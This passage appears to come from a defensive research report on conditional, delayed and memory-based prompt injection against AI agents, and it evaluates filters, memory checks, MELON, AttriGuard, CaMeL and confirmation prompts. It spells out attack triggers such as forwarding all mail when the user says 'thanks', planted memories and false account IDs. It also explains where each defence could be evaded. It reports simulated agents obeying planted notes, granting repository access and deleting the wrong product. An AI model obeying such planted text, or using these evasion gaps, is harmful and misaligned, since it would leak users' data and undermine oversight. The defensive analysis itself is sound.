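An agent should follow a conditional instruction in a manual from the user's own company, but the same instruction in an email from a stranger could be an attempt to steal customer data. A filter that checks only the wording can't distinguish the two cases. It would also need information about who wrote the text and whether the user had agreed to follow that person's instructions.

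A filter might still separate most attacks from most harmless rules if attackers ask for suspicious actions. The generator's payloads include turning off an account's extra login protection and deleting log files, which few manuals would tell an assistant to do after a "thanks". But such a filter would detect the payload more than the condition, and would have trouble with a payload that looked like routine work.

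The published tests can't settle the question. The harmless documents came from emails, Wikipedia, web pages, government reports and chatbot training sets. Some must contain harmless conditionals by chance, since people often write "if you have any questions, call me". But Szczepaniak and colleagues didn't collect manuals, policies or agent instruction files to test this, and they give no separate false-positive rate for texts with conditional instructions. DeFuse learned from Enron emails and generated attacks, so it might have learned to recognise conditional commands in general, or only to tell generated text from office emails.

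A good test would need harmless sentences built to resemble attacks. Li and Liu built such a set, NotInject, for individual words. Its 339 harmless sentences each contain one, two or three words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore". None of the open classifiers they first tested classified even 60% of these sentences correctly. A similar set for conditions would pair each attack with a legitimate rule that uses the same condition word and trigger, and perhaps the same tool.

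The closest evidence is PIShield's false-positive rate of 97.6% on Alpaca documents. These are instructions of all kinds, and most lack the conditions found in a manual, but the result shows what can happen when a filter treats every instruction as suspicious. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield may flag harmless instructions that belong in a document, and that these are often hard to distinguish from malicious ones. Retraining reduced PIShield's overall false-positive rate in documents to 1.0%, so it had learned to accept many ordinary instructions. That result doesn't show how it would treat a harmless rule beginning with "when the user says".

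An application could avoid some false alarms by not scanning files it trusts, but exempting skill files or a project's README would let through the attacks that used them in the Sleeper Attack benchmark and the product tests.

### New wording and attackers who adapt

Szczepaniak and colleagues tested whether DeFuse had just memorised its examples. They trained it on sentences made from 70% of each list in their generator and tested it on sentences made from the other 30%, repeating this with ten different splits. When they inserted the test injections into 100-word emails, DeFuse caught 88.0% of them on average and flagged 4.7% of harmless emails.

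That is a respectable result for such a simple filter, but clearly worse than with familiar wording, where it caught every injection in texts of the same length at a similar false-positive rate. Some of the drop may be due to the smaller training set, which had 2,000 generated attacks in each round. Catching all the unseen injections would have meant flagging 46% of the harmless emails on average. The new sentences also had the same kinds of goal as the old ones, so the test measures how well DeFuse handles new wording but not new goals.

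The unseen sentences were different, but nobody had written them to evade the filter. A real attacker could obtain a similar filter, try several versions of a sentence and keep one that scored low. Szczepaniak and colleagues say they haven't tested DeFuse against anyone who rephrases the condition to avoid detection. Its design suggests two weaknesses. It examines only 15 words at a time, so it never processes a condition in one paragraph together with a payload in another, and FastText represents wording much better than meaning.

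Meta also warns that attackers may develop ways around Prompt Guard 2. Of the four, only PIShield has a published test against attackers who try to evade it. Zou and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to both the probe and the target model, then used 100 rounds of automatic optimisation to search for text that would fool the probe and still control the model. PIShield missed 2% of the resulting texts in one collection and none in three others. The test used short texts and general injection methods rather than delayed conditions, and a longer search or a human attacker might do better.

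Some attacks with delayed effects would not need rewording to get past a filter that looks for conditions, because they contain none. Examples include plain instructions in a document store, false account numbers and Yair's planted questions to Gemini users.

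## Checks when memory is written and when a tool is called

Suppose a filter misses a sentence telling the assistant to forward all the user's emails when the user says "thanks", and the model reads it. The application can still block the forwarding call before running it. If the assistant tries to save the sentence to memory for later sessions, the application can block that too.

### What an agent may remember

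In the two-turn version of the attack, the injected sentence only has to stay in the conversation, so checking what is written to memory makes no difference. The check matters if the assistant saves the sentence, perhaps as a supposed user preference, and the user says "thanks" in a later session.

*MemoryDojo* describes a cycle in which software saves memories at the end of one session and retrieves them for the next. A defender can check a memory before the software saves it or after the software retrieves it. But the software may merge or reword what it saves, so a retrieved memory may no longer show that it came from a stranger's email. Unless the application recorded the source when it saved the memory, a check after retrieval can only examine the wording.

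In August 2026, Forcepoint proposed keeping such a record. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the application would store each memory with its source, the type of source, whether the user had confirmed it, and a risk score. It would also check for contradictions. The score combines several warning signs by rule of thumb. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* adds that the application could reject a high-risk memory, quarantine it, ask the user to confirm it or mark it as untrusted.

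The sentence about "thanks" should get a high score, since it came from an outside email, the user never confirmed it, and it is an instruction to send mail. But a flight time from an airline's email also comes from outside, and the user would want the assistant to remember it. The score would have to distinguish the two without the assistant having to ask the user about every flight.

Neither news report describes a test of the scoring. Forcepoint's proof of concept demonstrates the attack, in which a travel assistant reads hidden text on a web page, saves a fake booking provider as a fact in its memory and later recommends it. The proposal is sensible, but there is no evidence yet of how many poisoned memories it would catch or how many useful ones it would block.

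*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports experiments with a related defence, AM-Sentry, which combines a policy on what the agent may save with a screen on what it retrieves. AM-Sentry greatly reduced the success of a memory attack called GhostWriter while the agent remained useful. The retrieval screen can catch a bad memory that the save policy missed.

A check on saving also has to cover every way that text can enter memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) identifies four. Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for AI applications, lists them in its attack catalogue. The agent may save something explicitly or because a standing policy requires it. The software may also condense an old conversation to free up space, or turn past experience into a procedure for later use. A check on the agent's "save" tool would miss text that enters memory when the software condenses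 a conversation.

The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), describes a test in which Unit 42 used an indirect prompt injection to change the session summaries of an agent built with Amazon Bedrock. The summaries then carried malicious instructions into later sessions.

### The Sleeper Attack defence trial

Li and colleagues tested three defences on four models, with 450 cases per model. The first adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The second uses LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, to check tool results and mark unsafe ones as untrusted. The third uses a small safety model, AgentDoG1.5-4B, to check tool results and every proposed change to memory or a skill file, and blocks unsafe changes before the agent can save them. The table gives attack success rates.

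| Defence | Average | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.5-Plus | Qwen3.5-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.8% | 42.4% | 33.3% | 36.9% | 14.7% |
| Warning | 21.4% | 18.0% | 20.2% | 34.2% | 13.3% |
| LlamaGuard | 19.8% | 22.0% | 16.9% | 30.7% | 9.8% |
| Checks on content and writes | 16.4% | 16.9% | 15.1% | 22.2% | 11.3% |

The most thorough defence stopped about half of the attacks. The warning stopped about a third, but more than half of that improvement came from DeepSeek-R1, and the warning barely helped the two Qwen models.

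The drop from 19.8% to 16.4% may not be due to the checks on writes, because the last two defences also use different safety models. AgentDoG may be better than LlamaGuard at recognising malicious tool results. A fair test would compare AgentDoG with and without the write checks.

The averages also don't show where a write check could help. In a third of the cases, the text was planted in the conversation history, where the agent doesn't have to save anything. A third of all cases, spread across all three places, involved false facts. A false account number looks much like a real one, so a safety model that reads only the proposed note has little basis for blocking it. A record of the source would be more useful there because it would show that the number came from a web page and not from the user.

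The trial used simulated tools. Li and colleagues also reproduced the attack, without defences, in OpenCode, a coding agent, using working file, database and web tools in isolated workspaces. The attack succeeded in 40.0% of 150 tasks with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2. It therefore also works with real tools, though the defences might perform differently with them.

### MELON: rerunning the agent without the user's request

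Other defences wait until the agent proposes a tool call and then test where the call came from. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends mostly on the attacker's text and hardly at all on the user's request. In symbols, a successful attack looks like this:

P(call | request, outside text) ≈ P(call | outside text)

For a legitimate call, the left side should be much larger than the right.

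MELON checks for injected instructions by running the model twice. The original run has the user's request and the full history. The masked run has the collected tool results and a neutral prompt to summarize the content and carry out any instructions in it. If both runs produce a similar tool call, MELON stops the agent before the call runs.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an order to send money. The agent proposes a payment in both the original run and the masked run, which leaves out the user's request. This match indicates an attack. If the user had instead asked the agent to pay a bill described in the email, the agent in the masked run would normally find a bill but no instruction to pay it, so it would not propose a payment.

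The two runs may reach the malicious call at different times, because the original run might finish the user's task first. MELON therefore keeps a list of every call the masked run has proposed so far. It uses embeddings to compare calls by meaning, and for an email it compares the recipient but not the content.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON in AgentDojo with 629 attack cases. With GPT-4o, it reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 16.1% to 0.24%. It also reduced the share of normal tasks the agent completed from 80.4% to 68.0%. Repeating the user's request in the prompt recovered most of that loss, and the attack success rate was then 0.32%.

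MELON raised false alarms on nine normal tasks, all of which involved a user telling the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these tasks are real security risks. That's reasonable, but the false alarms would still keep the agent from doing what the user asked.

### AttriGuard: weakening the outside text instead

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also reruns the agent, but keeps the user's request and changes the outside text. A language model rewrites each tool result so that it keeps its facts but no longer reads as an instruction. It turns computer-like structures into ordinary prose and changes "you should send the report" into a statement that the text says the report should be sent. A stricter setting also weakens claims that one action requires another.

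The rerun keeps the agent's earlier actions unchanged so that small differences in planning don't build up. AttriGuard allows a proposed call if the rerun produces it too. If the rerun calls the same tool with different details, another language model judges whether the original call fits the user's task. If the rerun doesn't call the tool, AttriGuard blocks the call and warns the agent of a possible injection.

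He and colleagues compared the two methods with others, including CaMeL, on 882 AgentDojo attack cases. CaMeL plans an agent's actions before outside text can influence the plan. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash first, then Llama-3.3-70B. They averaged attack success over four kinds of attack and measured time during one of them.

| Defence | Normal tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Seconds per task |
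| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.6%, 59.8% | 16.9%, 15.5% | 11, 14 |
| MELON | 54.4%, 54.4% | 0.3%, 10.5% | 17, 29 |
| AttriGuard | 67.4%, 54.4% | 0%, 0% | 32, 41 |
| CaMeL | 38.0%, 37.0% | 0%, 0% | 165, 105 |

MELON did far worse on Llama here than in its inventors' test, where it reduced the attack success rate on the same model from 28.5% to 1.3%. The two teams used different sets of attacks, and He and colleagues left out some tasks, but those differences don't obviously explain the large gap.

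He and colleagues then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of each defence and up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. On Gemini, the attacker beat MELON in 82.0% of cases and AttriGuard in 6.6% (four cases). On Llama, it beat AttriGuard in 9.8%. They point out that an attacker who has never seen the user's request or the agent's responses would do worse, and acknowledge that AttriGuard offers no proof of security.

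### Whether either would notice "thanks"

The standard attacks in both evaluations contain instructions for the agent to act immediately. Neither evaluation therefore measured how the two methods would handle a trigger in the user's next message, which can only be inferred from their designs.

MELON would probably miss many such attacks, because masking the user's words also removes the trigger. In the original run, the user has said "thanks" and the agent proposes to forward the mail. In the masked run, nobody has said "thanks", so a model that applies the condition correctly does nothing. MELON finds no matching call and allows the forwarding, because it treats a call that depends on the user's words as legitimate.

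In Szczepaniak and colleagues' experiment, Grok-4.20 carried out about a third of the conditional instructions after the trigger and almost none before it. Some models act too early, as Llama-3.1-8B often did. MELON's neutral prompt might make this more common, since it tells the model to carry out any instructions it finds. If the masked run proposed the forwarding during the first turn, and MELON kept its list of calls for the second turn, MELON would catch the attack.

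If a developer runs the masked check only when a new tool result arrives, it won't run when the user says "thanks", because the email arrived a turn earlier.

AttriGuard should do better because its rerun keeps the word "thanks" and rewrites the planted sentence as a report that some text contains a request for forwarding when the user says thanks. If this rewording stops the model from obeying, the forwarding call disappears from the rerun and AttriGuard blocks the original call.

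However, AttriGuard probably has a weak spot because it rewrites tool results but replays the agent's earlier actions, including its text, unchanged. In Rehberger's attacks on Gemini, the assistant repeated the condition in its reply to the user. If an application kept that reply in the rerun, the instruction would remain unweakened, and the rerun might propose the same harmful call. Developers could rewrite the agent's replies too, at some risk of blocking actions that the agent had properly offered and the user had accepted.

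False facts are a problem for both methods. If a user asks to pay into a saved account and an attacker has changed the saved account number, the payment still follows from the request. AttriGuard's rewriting is supposed to preserve facts, so the rerun would probably use the same false number.

### Following untrusted text across turns

Google's early restriction on Gemini failed because it ended with the turn in which the outside text arrived. An application could instead label the text as untrusted and pass the label on to anything the model derives from it. The simplest rule is that an output is only as trustworthy as its least trusted input:

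trust(output) = min(trust of each input)

Under this rule, the stranger's email is untrusted, and so is everything the model writes with the email in its context. The forwarding call after "thanks" would get the same label, and the application could refuse to run it. But it would also refuse any forwarding the user really asked for later in the conversation, so one email would be enough to disable the assistant's mail tool until the user started a new chat.

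*AgentArmor*, from researchers at ByteDance, tracks the influences on each tool call in more detail. It turns the agent's log into a graph whose nodes include prompts, tools, parameters and results. Each connection records either where a piece of data came from or which earlier text seems to have led the agent to choose an action. AgentArmor then assigns security labels to the nodes and checks them against a policy before a tool runs.

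In the "thanks" example, the address for the forwarded mail appears only in the stranger's email. The graph should therefore connect that email to the recipient of the forwarding call, even if the analysis concludes that the user's "thanks" led to the call. An instruction to open a window gives the analysis less evidence, because it needs no address or other detail from the attacker. AgentArmor would have to infer correctly that the email, and not the user, led to the action. This is also an inference, because the reported results don't cover delayed triggers separately.

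AgentArmor's developers report that it reduced the average attack success rate on AgentDojo to 3%, while completion of normal tasks fell by about 1%.

CaMeL separates planning from reading more strictly. It makes the plan without the outside text, so an email can supply data for a planned step but can't add a step. A request to summarize a message leads to a plan to read and summarize it, and "thanks" by itself shouldn't lead to a tool call.

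This protection depends on what the planner receives in the second turn. If it gets the assistant's earlier summary and the summary repeats the planted sentence, the attacker's text reaches the planner. If it gets only the user's messages, it lacks the context to interpret a reply such as "yes, send that one".

In He and colleagues' comparison, CaMeL's strictness lowered the completion rate for normal tasks by about 20 percentage points relative to undefended agents, and made tasks take roughly 14 times as long on Gemini and seven times as long on Llama. Many useful tasks require an agent to read something before deciding what to do next, and a plan made in advance handles these badly. Companies may accept these drawbacks for a payments agent but not for a general assistant.

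Tracking across sessions also requires storing the label with the memory. If the assistant saves a note from the email and the application drops the label, the note will look like the assistant's own knowledge in the next session. Forcepoint's proposal to store the source with each memory would supply the missing information.

### What a "yes" proves

An application can also ask the user to approve a risky tool call before running it, as Google now does with some of Gemini's actions. This can work well against a delayed injection, because a user who has just said "thanks" and is then asked whether to forward all their mail has good reason to refuse.

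The user's reply is only useful evidence if it would be different when the user objected. A likelihood ratio expresses this:

P("yes" | the user wants the action) / P("yes" | the user doesn't want it)

If a window names the action and the recipient, a user who doesn't want the action will rarely press "yes", so the ratio is high. In Rehberger's memory attack, Gemini offered to say more about Einstein. A user who wanted to hear more would say "yes" whether or not they wanted Gemini to save a false age. The ratio was therefore close to one, and the "yes" was almost no evidence of consent. "Thanks" is also weak evidence of consent, because people say it out of politeness.

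An attacker may be able to influence the assistant's last question, as Yair did with Gemini, so checking that the user's reply fits it isn't enough. The application should write the confirmation question itself, based on the actual tool call, and accept an answer only to that question.

A user's answers to ordinary questions can also help an attacker. In one of Li and colleagues' simulated runs, a user asked Qwen3.5-Plus for coffee shops. The agent followed a planted note and asked for the ID of a private code repository and the name of a collaborator. The user supplied both, and the agent gave that person access to the repository and returned a list of coffee shops. The user had never agreed to share the repository.

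Even a specific confirmation can fail when the attacker has changed a stored fact. In another run, Qwen3.5-Flash asked for confirmation before following a direct injected order to delete a product from an online shop. The attacker then tried planting a false product ID in the conversation history instead. When the user later asked the model to remove a discontinued product, it deleted the wrong one. To catch the error, a confirmation would have had to show the product's name, because few people would recognise a wrong ID.

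Confirmations also take up the user's time. People who see one for every email will probably start approving them without reading, and a driver using a voice assistant can't read one. It makes sense to reserve them for actions that are hard to undo and for calls that depend on untrusted text.

### Checking the whole record

Hadis Karimipour and a colleague at the University of Calgary studied 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. iXBT reports that IEEE Access published the study. One of the two researchers describes it in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*. The article gives the example of someone slipping a sentence into an employee's notebook that says a certain person's requests are already approved. The sentence has no effect until that person makes a request.

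The study covered four kinds of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Here "backdoor" means an attack through the agent's memory, not its training. Backdoor and slow-drift attacks could look normal for most of an interaction, and evaluations that examined one step at a time could miss them until the effects appeared near the end.

If someone testing an agent before release plants an instruction, sees no harmful action and stops, they will record a success for the defence even though the attack could still work later. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-Plus a second trigger in a new session, many of the attacks that had failed worked. The test has to continue through the save, the later request and the tool call. Because the Calgary attacks were simulated, they don't show how common such attacks are in ordinary use.

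The finding is less discouraging for a check that runs while the agent is working. If the harm becomes visible only at the last step, the application can still prevent it by checking the call before it runs. However, the last step may look routine. An assistant sends emails all day, and one may be suspicious because of where the assistant got the address.

Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, looks for such a sign in the order of tool calls. When an agent looks up addresses through a memory tool, an attack can succeed only if the agent recalls a fact from memory before it sends an email. That order is easy to find in a log, even if the text of the memory looks harmless. But a user who asks the assistant to email their accountant could produce the same two calls, so an application would probably need more evidence before blocking anything.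 The sign is also absent when the address is already in the conversation, as in the "thanks" example.

Li and colleagues point out that investigators won't find the malicious web page or email in the log of the later request after an attack, because the agent read it during an earlier one. That log may record only that the agent recalled a note and acted on it. To find out who wrote the note, investigators need the earlier session's log and a record linking the two sessions.
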